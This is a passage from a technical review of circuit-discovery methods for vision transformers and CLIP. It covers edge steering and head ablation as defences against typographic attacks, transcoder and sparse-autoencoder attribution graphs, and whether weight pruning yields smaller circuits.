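Random edges are a weak baseline, however. A simpler method might find equally good locations by choosing the components whose outputs change most when text appears. Random sets should also affect the same layers and types of component as the circuit. Without these controls, the experiment shows that Vi-CD's choice is better than chance, but not that finding good locations requires a search over edges.

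### Edges or whole components

It isn't clear that the intervention acts on edges. Żukowska and colleagues say they intervene only on circuit edges, but their formula changes the sender's output, and they compute one direction per sender at each position. A head in layer 4 has 18 outgoing edges in Vi-CD's graph. If the circuit contains three of them and steering changes the head's output, the other 15 receivers get the changed output too. Two circuits with the same senders but different edges would then produce the same intervention.

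In that case, the random controls would have as many edges as the circuit but would change a different number of components. A random set of 200 of the graph's 2,041 edges would start from about 105 of its 157 senders, while a circuit of 200 edges might use far fewer. Many random sets would also include the circuit's own senders, so it is somewhat surprising that edges outside the circuit gave almost no protection. Perhaps the code does limit the change to particular receivers, or perhaps the attack depends on a few senders that random sets often miss.

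A direct test of the edges would keep the same sending components and change only which of their edges are steered. One could subtract the word's direction from what a head sends along its circuit edges, then repeat the experiment using only the head's other edges. If both versions blocked the attack equally well, circuit discovery would have found useful components but not the right connections. For now, the steering results are stronger evidence about which components matter than about which edges do.

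### Weapons in the wrong captions

Żukowska and colleagues also tried steering on a task with no text in the images. *RoCOCO* (Park, Um and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models notice a single wrong word in a caption. It takes 25,000 captions of everyday photographs and adds a copy of each with one noun replaced. In one caption, a woman holding a red umbrella became a woman holding a red gun. A model ranks all 50,000 captions by their similarity to a photograph and should place one of the photograph's real captions first.

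The altered captions are hard to reject because Park and colleagues replaced the noun whose removal changed the caption's text vector least. In the umbrella caption, removing "tram" changes the vector more than removing "umbrella" does. When the replacements were words for dangerous things, the original CLIP ViT-B/32 ranked an altered caption first for 19.7% of photographs. Żukowska and colleagues report a starting rate of 11.68% for their OpenCLIP model.

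They took class circuits for three weapons and suppressed the weapon directions in the image encoder at a steering strength of 0.4. The captions and the text encoder stayed the same.

| Circuit | Altered caption first, circuit edges | Altered caption first, random edges | Correct caption first, circuit edges | Correct caption first, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault rifle | 5.15% | 9.09% | 42.36% | 41.69% |
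| Revolver | 5.69% | 9.23% | 42.01% | 41.49% |
| Rifle | 4.86% | 8.79% | 43.47% | 41.95% |

Without steering, the correct caption came first 40.42% of the time. Random edges, used as a control, achieve about 40% of the circuits' reduction, so much of the benefit comes from removing weapon directions almost anywhere, and the rest depends on the circuit. A strength of 0.3 might be the better setting, since the rifle circuit then lets through slightly more altered captions (5.59%) but ranks the correct caption first more often (44.33%).

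Żukowska and colleagues suggest that ordinary photographs contain traces of danger-related concepts, which steering removes. But every weapon caption added to this test is wrong, so a model that could no longer recognise weapons would do well on it. The experiment also needs photographs that do show weapons, with captions that correctly mention them. If steering lowered the ranking of those captions, the apparent gain in safety would come partly from a reduced ability to recognise weapons, which would be a serious fault in a system that moderates images.

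### Switching off the heads that read

Dyslexify also defends CLIP by changing selected components, but it changes only attention heads and doesn't need a separate direction for each word. Hufe and colleagues first looked for heads that attend to text. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of the class token's attention to patches went to those with text. If 50% of a head's attention goes to the class token, 30% to text patches and 20% to other patches, the head scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 on that image. The text covered two rows of patches, so a ViT-B/16 head that spread its attention evenly would score 2/14, or about 0.14.

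They then went through the heads from the highest score down. For each one, they set its contribution to the class token to zero, left its contributions to the patches intact, and kept the change if accuracy on images with text improved. They stopped when accuracy on clean images had fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row had failed to help.

In ViT-B, Dyslexify selected 8 of 144 heads. Switching them off raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with added words from 46.9% to 66.8%, while accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 74.4% to 75.0%. Dyslexify recovered about 73% of the accuracy lost to the attack, compared with 69% for Vi-CD's steering against large text. The comparison is rough because the models differ and ImageNet-100 has a tenth as many classes. But Dyslexify used one set of heads for many words, and switching off the same heads also helped on photographs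 of real objects with handwritten notes stuck to them. On the largest such dataset, with 1,000 images, ViT-B's accuracy rose by 12 points.

Hufe and colleagues also varied how the selected heads divided their attention between the class token and the patches. The attack worked less often as the class token's share increased, and became stronger when they reduced that share. This graded effect in both directions is good evidence that the heads carry the written word to the class token.

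The defence makes the model much worse at reading. ViT-B's accuracy fell by 30.5 points to 25.0% on a word-recognition test with a short list of candidate words. Steering against a single word might preserve more of this ability, but Żukowska and colleagues don't report a reading test.

Another way to protect a model is to run a text detector and blur whatever it finds. Hufe and colleagues tried this, and it beat Dyslexify on attacked images for all five model sizes, with 79.6% against 68.8% on ViT-G. Blurring changed accuracy on clean images by less than 0.3 points. These results make Dyslexify hard to justify by its protection alone. Its main advantages are that it changes the model once, which avoids the extra step blurring needs for every image, and that it helps explain how the attack works.

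Liu and colleagues lose less accuracy on clean images by switching off a selected head only when its contribution to the class token is unusually large. Averaged over five models, this raised accuracy on clean images from 80.5% to 81.4% for one way of selecting heads, almost matching the unaltered models' 81.5%. But it also weakened protection against attacks, with accuracy on one set of attacked photographs falling from 82.4% to 76.8%. The ReLU in Vi-CD's formula has a similar purpose, since it limits steering to outputs that point towards the written word.

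The two defences suggest different places where the written word becomes important. Hufe and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the word from the class token after each layer. The classifiers' accuracy was low in the first half of the network and rose sharply in the second, which also contained the heads with exceptionally high text scores. In Vi-CD's experiments, steering edges into early layers was enough to reduce attack success substantially. Both findings could be correct if early layers recognise letters in the patch tokens and later heads copy the word to the class token. Training the same classifiers on the patch tokens would test this explanation.

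### Steering in language models

Vi-CD's steering formula is a version of directional ablation, which researchers use to control language models. Żukowska and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues, who traced a language model's refusals to a single direction in its activations. Vi-CD instead uses a separate direction for each component and position, which gives finer control but requires estimating many more directions from the same image pairs. Vi-CD also removes the projection onto a direction only when it is positive, whereas ordinary directional ablation removes it whatever its sign.

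For Dyslexify, Hufe and colleagues based their attention score on a method for detecting prompt injection, in which text in a language model's input diverts it from its instructions. A typographic attack is similar because the model treats text in the image as evidence of what the image shows. Switching off a head is cruder than removing a direction because it removes everything the head contributes to the class token, including any information unrelated to text.

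Neither intervention automatically protects language models that receive images through a CLIP-like encoder. Many of these models use the patch vectors rather than the class token, so text can still reach them after Dyslexify has removed it from the class token. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore set the selected heads' outputs to zero at every position, and tested seven such models on questions about images with misleading text. Average accuracy rose by only 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points, compared with 12 to 23 points when they used the same way of selecting heads to protect CLIP classifiers from handwritten notes. The gains may be smaller because the language model can read any text that remains in the patch vectors, or because the selected heads are less important in those encoders.

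## Circuits made of neurons and learned features

Heads and MLP blocks are coarse units for a circuit because one component can serve many concepts. Each MLP block in ViT-B contains 3,072 neurons, which may respond to stripes, grass and wheels, and all of their output travels along the same edges. If the zebra circuit and the school bus circuit both keep the edge from the MLP block of layer 4 to the attention of layer 7, the edge doesn't show what information it carries in each circuit. To find out, researchers can divide the blocks into their neurons, or into features that a second network learns from the model's activations.

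### Circuits of neurons

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* reports that the neuron circuits it finds causally affect the model's output, and that editing them can defend large pretrained models against adversarial attacks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues) describes the method as one for convolutional networks. For transformers, it cites *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025), which looks for a path of influential neurons through the model. A single path is easy to follow, but it can't show signals combining, as when stripes and leg shapes both activate a zebra detector.

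In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) used graphs with several edges per neuron to study why CLIP fails on some kinds of drawing. They trained CLIP models on photographs mixed with sketches, clip art, paintings and doodles, but left out some classes from one style. For example, a model might see photographs of dogs and doodles of cats, but no doodles of dogs. Doodles were the hardest style. One model recognised 46.2% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 0.7% from classes it had not.

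To build a circuit for one class in one style, Kempf and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect on the class logit and kept the top 10% of neurons in each layer. They then linked each of these neurons to the three earlier neurons that affected it most. They compared circuits for the same class in different styles, using a similarity measure that accounts for each neuron's connections. Doodle circuits had an average similarity of 0.218 to those for other styles, compared with 0.268 for the remaining styles.

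Kempf and colleagues conclude that CLIP needs to share circuitry between styles to generalise. This is plausible, since a separate mechanism for doodles couldn't use what the model has learned about dogs from photographs. But their evidence is a modest difference in similarity for the one style that failed badly, and they didn't test whether increasing the sharing improves accuracy.

Vi-CD is described as the first method for finding edge-based circuits in vision transformers, but this is true only for graphs of heads and MLP blocks. In 2025, Kim and colleagues presented graphs with edges between learned features of vision transformers. Kempf and colleagues' graphs are a less certain counterexample because their default image encoder was a ResNet-50, so the graphs may describe a convolutional network.

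Neurons are also hard to interpret in transformers. Kim and colleagues had people look at a mix of pictures showing what activates neurons and learned features, and rate how interpretable each was without knowing which was which. The learned features scored higher in every layer, both with the researchers and with 16 participants from outside the field. Neuron circuits such as those in *Certified Circuits* can therefore be stable but still hard to interpret.

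### Replacing neurons with features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of learned features. It has many more features than the vector has entries, but only a few are active at once. Training adjusts the features so that their combination closely reproduces the original vector. Because so few are active, each one tends to stand for something more specific than a neuron does, such as the colour green or an animal's forehead.

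Transcoders have the same form but a different target. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

$$z = \phi(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $z$ holds the features' activations, and $\phi$ sets all but the largest activations to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The transcoder can therefore replace the MLP block, and its connections show how the block turns earlier features into later ones.

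*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) found that transcoders with more features, or more active features, reproduced CLIP's computation better, but each feature was less specific. The paper chose 6,144 features, with 35 active. For a model of the same size, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 49,152 features per layer, with 1,024 active. Two feature graphs of the same model can therefore differ greatly in size before anyone searches for a circuit.

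### Tracing back from the logit

With transcoders in place, a researcher can build an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributed to later features and to the prediction. For one photograph of a zebra, the steps are:

1. Replace every MLP block with its transcoder. Store the difference between the block's real output and the transcoder's, and add it back as an error node, so that the output on this photograph doesn't change.
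2. Hold the other nonlinear parts fixed. Each head keeps the attention weights it had on this photograph, and each LayerNorm keeps dividing by the same number.
3. Compute how much each active feature contributes to the zebra logit, and keep the largest contributors.
4. Compute what contributed to those features, and continue back to the embedded image. Then prune the weakest nodes and edges.

Once the nonlinear parts are fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, plus a constant. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

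$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; f_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(s)\top} J\, f_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $J$ describes how the fixed model carries a vector from one place to the other. Suppose a stripe feature has an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of (0.5, 1), and a zebra feature has an encoder vector of (1, 2). If both are at the same position and nothing between them changes the signal, the contribution is 2 × (0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2) = 5. If the stripes are on a patch and the zebra feature is at the class token, a head has to move the signal. With an attention weight of 0.4, and assuming the head copies the vector unchanged, the contribution is 2.

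The method comes from language models. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) credit the graphs to Ameisen and colleagues (2025) and the transcoders to Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024). In *DifFRACT*, they apply both to transformers that generate images from text. Each graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on an H100 graphics processor. A typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes, or roughly 1,000 after they merge copies of the same feature at different positions. As in Vi-CD's graph, merging positions can hide effects that cancel.

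With the attention weights fixed, the graph shows what each head moved but not why it attended to that patch. Suppose the striped patch also has a leg feature that would contribute 3 before attention, alongside 5 from the stripes. With a weight of 0.4, the patch supplies 0.4 × (5 + 3) = 3.2, and the graph attributes 2 of this to the stripes. But the head may have attended to the patch because of the stripes. If its attention would fall to 0.1 without them, only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 would remain, so removing the stripes lowers the contribution by 2.9. The extra 0.9 is information about the leg, which reached the class token only because the stripes drew attention to the patch. Vi-CD's shared attention input also leaves this effect through keys and queries unlabelled, though Vi-CD does let the attention change when it patches an edge.

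### Features in the residual stream

Kim and colleagues built their residual replacement model (NeurIPS 2025) with sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. They trained one on the residual stream of each layer in a supervised ViT, in CLIP and in DINOv2, an image encoder that learns without labels or captions. The nodes of their graph are features, averaged over positions, and the edges connect neighbouring layers. Heads and MLP blocks are not nodes, so their effects appear only indirectly, in the strength of the edges.

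For an edge from feature $u$ to feature $d$ in the next layer, the importance is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

where $m$ is the class logit relative to the average logit, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose a graffiti feature is 2 above its median. If each unit of graffiti adds 0.5 to a freight car feature, and each unit of that adds 0.4 to the logit, the edge's importance is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

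The search starts in the last layer with the features that matter most to the class. In each earlier layer, it picks the features with the strongest edges to those already chosen. Ranking features by their total effect instead can favour ones that act outside the circuit. Because Kim and colleagues need only effects summed over positions, they compute a circuit for one image in a few seconds. They also correct the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers.

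The table gives their faithfulness scores, in percent, averaged over circuit sizes and measured on 1,500 ImageNet photographs:

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Neurons, edge-based search, corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Features, ranked by total effect | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features, edge-based search | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
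| Features, edge-based search, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Circuits made of learned features clearly outperformed circuits made of neurons when both were found with the same search. Correcting the gradients brought the largest improvement, 20 to 30 percentage points. Gradient noise may also have contributed to the poor results of EAP and EAP-IG in the Vi-CD benchmark, since both methods rely on gradients. Running them with corrected gradients would test this.

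Their test of necessity is less informative, because removing random features of the model destroyed 78% to 90% of the measured behaviour, compared with over 99% for removing the circuit. In a third test, Kim and colleagues ablated the circuit's features in one layer to check whether its internal connections are real. The activations of its later features fell by about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The connections are therefore real, although much of what activates the later features lies outside the circuit.

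The circuits are easy to follow. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, features for green colour dominate the early layers. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6 and for round fruits by layer 8, and in layer 9 a feature responds only to Granny Smiths. Another circuit builds a curve detector from colour contrasts, then lines, then simpler curves, much as Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1. Some early features reflect the patch grid, which a convolutional network doesn't have. One detects L-shaped corners but doesn't respond when the corner spans several patches.

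A readable circuit can also reveal that a prediction relies on a misleading cue. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and the ViT's freight car circuit contained a graffiti feature. Kim and colleagues looked at a single photograph from each of seven classes and ablated the misleading feature. The model's score for distinguishing images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses all the training images of each class reached 0.917, so one photograph per class was enough for most of the gain. But a person had to recognise graffiti as a misleading cue, and Kim and colleagues chose classes in which earlier work had already found such cues.

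### Reading connections from the weights

An attribution graph describes one photograph. Chen and colleagues also wanted a graph of what a model does in general, such as fur texture leading to a four-legged animal and then to a dog. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature in one layer helps to predict the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The weight between features $s$ and $t$ is the dot product of everything $s$ writes before $t$ with the encoder vector of $t$:

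$$w_{s\to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t}\Big\rangle$$

This requires no images once the transcoder is trained. But two features can have a large weight between them and never be active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by how often both features are active at once. They call the result input-invariant, but that is too strong because those frequencies depend on the dataset. The formula also leaves out attention heads, so it can show that a stripe feature would activate a zebra feature at the same position, but not whether any head carries information about stripes to the class token.

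To test the graph, they replaced the ten most important upstream features for a class with their averages and measured accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes:

| Features ablated | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten random ones | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Ten with the largest raw weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ten that occur together most often | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
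| Ten with the largest combined scores | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined score identifies important features in all three models, and does so better than either of its parts. The evidence is strongest for CLIP. DINO's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, which is weaker evidence given that ablating random features changed CLIP's accuracy by 6 points.

Chen and colleagues also built graphs for single images. In one for a school bus, colours and textures lead to wheels and windows, then to the bus. These graphs were consistently more faithful than ones built from sparse autoencoders. However, correcting the gradients raised Kim and colleagues' score for CLIP by 30 points without changing the features, so how researchers estimate effects may matter as much as the kind of dictionary. Chen and colleagues use the global graph to find misleading cues without being told what to look for, and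 they report an 11.0% improvement over existing methods at removing such cues on the Waterbird dataset.

### How CLIP recognises "angry"

An icon with a red face and flames conveys anger, although nothing in a picture looks like anger itself. Ding and colleagues tested whether vision transformers recognise abstract concepts through concrete ones in this way. They call this metonymic grounding, after metonymy, the use of one thing to stand for a related one.

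The researchers collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 concepts that people rate as abstract but easy to picture. A language model listed the things visible in each icon, and human annotators checked a sample. Some icons contain the name of the concept in writing, so the researchers sorted them all into icons without the word, icons that consist mainly of the word, and icons that combine the word with pictures. They then traced circuits for 1,000 icons of each kind in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 and in DINOv2. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it can't score how well an icon matches a word like "angry". For that model they used substitutes, such as the icon's similarity to the average embedding of other angry icons.

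The circuits in CLIP contain 162 features on average. To measure each feature's importance, Ding and colleagues assign the logit one unit of credit and pass it backwards along the positive edges. If a fire feature contributes 3 to the logit and a face feature contributes 1, the fire feature receives 0.75 and the face feature 0.25, and each divides its share among its own sources. Most of the credit ended up in the early and middle layers, with peaks at layers 0–1 and 4–5 (counting from 0) and a sharp fall after layer 6.

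Part of this pattern could come from the measure. If the logit and every feature in a 12-layer model drew equally on the embedded image and on each earlier layer, credit passed back from the logit would go through the first layer half of the time and through the last layer one time in 13. Some concentration in early layers would therefore appear even if no layer were special. The second peak, at layers 4–5, is harder to explain this way.

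Features for colours and simple shapes are the most common at every depth, but objects, abstract ideas and text make up a larger share in later layers. Three annotators judged 300 strong links between a concrete feature and a concept. Where a majority agreed, the feature was recognisably related to the concept in 74.6% of the links, compared with 22.9% of deliberately mismatched pairs, but only 45.6% of the links were strictly metonymic. A feature's importance was almost unrelated to how often the words for the feature and the concept appeared together in CLIP's training captions, with correlations of about 0.07.

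The labels make the circuits look simpler than they are. Ding and colleagues label each feature with the concepts its activation correlates with, but leave out any that are absent from the icon in question. A feature that responds to both red things and circles is labeled "red" in an icon without circles. The path from fire to anger may therefore run through features that represent several concepts.

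CLIP processes icons with writing through a different route. For icons that consist mainly of the word, many paths lead from basic visual features, such as black strokes, to features for fonts and lettering, and then to the logit. These paths form a cluster well apart from the others. The route is much weaker in DINOv2, which makes sense because DINOv2 was trained without captions. These results fit the evidence from typographic attacks that CLIP recognizes words in an image, but Ding and colleagues didn't test whether blocking the text route leaves recognition of pictures intact.

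To test whether the circuits affect the model's predictions, the researchers added random noise to the most important features. Moderately strong noise on enough features to account for half of the credit cut the probability of the right concept by a factor of about seven. The same noise on an equal number of features outside the circuit had almost no effect. That control is fairly weak because about 95% of the features are inactive on any one image. Active features of similar strength would make a better comparison.

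The last experiment shows how incomplete the circuits are. When Ding and colleagues kept only the circuit in CLIP and ablated all other features, the logit was close to its value with everything ablated, no better than for a random circuit. They then restored features outside the circuit, starting with the most active. With 3% restored, the logit recovered to 50% of its original value, and with 4% to 98%. Without the real circuit, the logit stayed low even when they restored every outside feature.

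If the 4% refers to all of the model's 589,824 features, it is about 23,600 features, or most of the active ones. If it refers only to active features, it is about 1,200, which is still seven times the size of the average circuit. Either way, the circuit is far from sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary is better, although the tests for this ablate features with strong noise, which can disrupt the rest of the model as well as remove information.

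### Image features inside a language model

Yang, Xiong and colleagues used the same tools on Gemma-3-4B, a model that answers questions about images, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026). They put transcoders in its language model but not in its vision encoder, so their graphs start at the output of the vision transformer and don't cover the computation inside it. Features that combine visual and verbal meaning appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. When they suppressed the Mars features on a picture of Mars and activated the Earth features, the model's answer changed to Earth. These are case studies of a single model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effort of grouping features by hand makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

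### Components compared with features

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| What a node is | A component of the model | A unit in a substitute trained on the model's activations |
| Finding out what it represents | Needs separate experiments | Start from the images that activate it most |
| Typical scope | One class, many images | One image |
| Main source of error | Opposing effects merged in one edge | Imperfect reconstruction, fixed attention |

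When Ding and colleagues replaced all twelve of CLIP's MLP blocks with transcoders, accuracy on icons fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%, but the top prediction changed on about one icon in ten. For those icons, an explanation of the substitute model may be wrong about CLIP itself. Adding error nodes restores the exact output on a given image, but nobody can interpret those nodes. Vi-CD's graph has no substitution errors because every test runs the model's own components.

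Faithfulness scores don't show which kind of graph is better, because the experiments used different measures and ablations. Vi-CD's circuits for ViT-B reached almost full accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. Kim and colleagues' feature circuits recovered an average of 94% of the logit for their ViT, whereas Ding and colleagues' circuits recovered almost nothing on their own. A fair comparison would build both kinds of circuit for the same ViT-B classes and replace everything outside each circuit with activations from the same inpainted photographs.

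Researchers could also combine Vi-CD with transcoders. Vi-CD could first find the edges that matter for zebras, and a transcoder could then split an edge that starts at an MLP block into features. Patching these features one at a time would show whether the zebra and school bus circuits use the edge from layer 4 to layer 7 for different information. However, most edges in Vi-CD's graph start at attention heads, which transcoders don't replace. Splitting those edges would require sparse autoencoders trained on the heads' outputs.

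## Whether sparser weights give smaller circuits

Transcoders make a trained model easier to interpret by replacing part of it. Researchers can also change the model itself so that most of its weights are zero. An MLP neuron in ViT-B reads from all 768 entries of the residual stream and writes to all of them, so explaining it means considering 1,536 connections. With 99% of its weights removed, it would have about 15. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, sparse weights naturally give sparse circuits if one treats neurons and single entries of the residual stream as the model's features. Experiments on language models support this, but pruned vision transformers have not behaved the same way.

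### Language models trained with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

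Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must tell from an earlier line whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they trained a mask over the model's nodes, a method that Zhang later adapted for images. The nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a block reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. Every nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. They then looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

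Circuits in the sparse models had roughly a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with comparable pretraining loss. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the model needed them.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 edges in total, so a researcher might be able to trace this circuit without examples of the task.

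A circuit for nested brackets averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. Long lists did have this effect, both in the whole model and in dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a small edge count.

They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to trace without examples. The pruning procedure also rescales and shifts the final logits, and they are unsure whether this is justified in general. Drori adds in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that similar masks have performed well on vision tasks even in models with random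 weights.

The main practical obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights also remains difficult. To study existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) has since extended the study of sparse models to single weights.

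### Vision transformers pruned after training

Zhang started from trained vision transformers, mainly DeiT-III. DeiT-B, an earlier model of the same size, served as a check on 20 classes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, mostly with Wanda, and trained each pruned model for two more epochs to recover accuracy. Some models were finetuned on image labels, and others were trained to reproduce the dense model's output probabilities (distillation).

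Pruning could simplify a model by dividing its neurons into groups that have little to do with each other. To measure this, Zhang treats each MLP block as a graph of 768 inputs, 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, and uses the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a connection. A clustering algorithm divides the graph into 12 groups $V_i$, and the normalised cut is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{W(V_i,\bar V_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(V_i)}$$

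where $W(V_i,\bar V_i)$ is the total strength of the connections leaving a group and $\mathrm{vol}(V_i)$ adds up the connection strengths of all its nodes. If there were two groups with totals of 10 and 8, joined by connections with a strength of 2, the cut would be 2/10 + 2/8 = 0.45. The modularity gap is how far the cut lies below the average for copies of the block with shuffled weights.

The table compares the pruned versions of DeiT-III with the dense model, which has a modularity gap of 0.27 and an average class circuit containing 15.0% of the nodes. The last column shows averages over 100 classes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

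| Pruned model | Same top prediction as the dense model | Modularity gap | Change in circuit size, percentage points of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, finetuned | 87.8% | 0.54 | +0.75 (0.50 to 1.00) |
| 70%, distilled | 90.7% | 0.55 | +0.57 (0.37 to 0.78) |
| 90%, finetuned | 65.1% | 1.03 | +0.72 (0.23 to 1.19) |
| 90%, distilled | 67.0% | 1.03 | +0.84 (0.36 to 1.31) |

The weights became more modular, yet the circuits grew slightly, to between 15.6% and 15.9% of the nodes. One reason may be that the groups are still far from separate. The cut would be 0 for twelve unconnected groups and about 11 for a random division into equal groups, so even a gap of 1.03 is small. Up to 70% pruning, the rise in modularity also comes mostly from which positions keep a weight. When Zhang shuffled the surviving weights among those positions only, the gap was 0.33 after both 10% and 70% pruning.

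Finetuning alone can change a model, so Zhang also finetuned the dense model without pruning it. Its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6%, and its circuits grew by 0.24 points. Circuits in the finetuned 70% model were a further 0.58 points larger, so finetuning explains less than a third of the increase. The distilled models don't need this control, because distilling the dense model into itself would leave it almost unchanged.

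DeiT-B gave a similar but less certain result. Its circuits grew by 1.1 to 1.6 points after Wanda pruning, but two of the four intervals included zero. Single neurons did not become consistently more specific either. Compared with the finetuned dense models, 70% pruning made neurons better at distinguishing classes in DeiT-III and worse in DeiT-B.

### Why weights and nodes give different answers

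In a layer that connects 10 inputs to 10 neurons with 100 weights, a circuit of 5 inputs and 5 neurons has 25 weights. If pruning removes 70% of the layer's weights evenly, about 7.5 remain in the circuit. By weight count, the circuit is now less than a third of its original size, although it contains the same nodes and still has a quarter of the layer's weights. Even if it grew to 6 inputs and 6 neurons, it would have only about 11 weights.

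DeiT-III follows this pattern. Under a broad rule that counts most weights feeding a circuit node, the average circuit in the dense model contains 22.8% of the model's weights. In the pruned models, circuits contain a larger share of the remaining weights, by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. In DeiT-B, circuits in the pruned models have 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights than those in the dense model. Removing 70% of a model's weights makes it 3.3 times smaller, and removing 90% makes it 10 times smaller, so the circuits shrank slightly less than the models did.

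Sparser weights still help by leaving fewer connections to examine. But 22.8% of the roughly 85 million weights in DeiT-III's blocks is about 19 million, and after 70% pruning a circuit still has about 6 million. Gao and colleagues read nine edges one by one, which nobody could do with 6 million weights.

Classes whose circuits had more nodes in the dense DeiT-III tended to lose more accuracy after 90% pruning, with rank correlations of 0.44 for Wanda and 0.54 for magnitude pruning. However, adding circuit size to other known predictors clearly improved forecasts of this loss for new classes only under magnitude pruning.

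The first version of Zhang's paper, from March 2026, emphasised that pruning 70% of the weights cut circuits from 32.4% to 12.9% of the dense model's edges, a 2.5-fold reduction, but raised their share of nodes from 29.0% to 41.6%. Zhang called this "representation spreading", meaning that pruning distributes the computation over more nodes. But removing only 10% of the weights had already raised the share of nodes to 36.4%, more than half of the increase. The dense model had not been finetuned, and the circuits were not matched for fidelity, so much of the difference probably had causes other than pruning.

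The current version still concludes that pruning doesn't simplify class circuits, but it reports a growth in nodes of less than one point, down from more than 12. It also tests directly whether pruning spreads class information across more neurons, by training small classifiers to recognise a class from the most informative MLP neurons. In early layers, classifiers using eight neurons scored 0.880 after 70% pruning and 0.884 in the finetuned dense model, where 1 is perfect. Later layers didn't change. Zhang therefore found no spreading up to 70% pruning, though early layers lost some class information at 90%.

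### Extraction choices that change the comparison

The method used to find circuits involves several choices that can change the result as much as pruning does. The table shows how much larger circuits are in the distilled 90% model than in the dense model, in percentage points of nodes. The comparison of fidelity measures uses 100 classes, and the other comparisons use 20.

| What varies | Zhang's main choice | Alternative |
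|---|---|---|
| Order of training images | Shuffled: +1.46 | Sorted by class: +6.1 |
| Values for ablated nodes | Averages: +1.46 | Activations from other images: +0.18 |
| Measure of fidelity | Kappa: +0.84 | Raw agreement: −0.53 |
| LayerNorm | Clamped: +0.29 | Unclamped: −2.32 |

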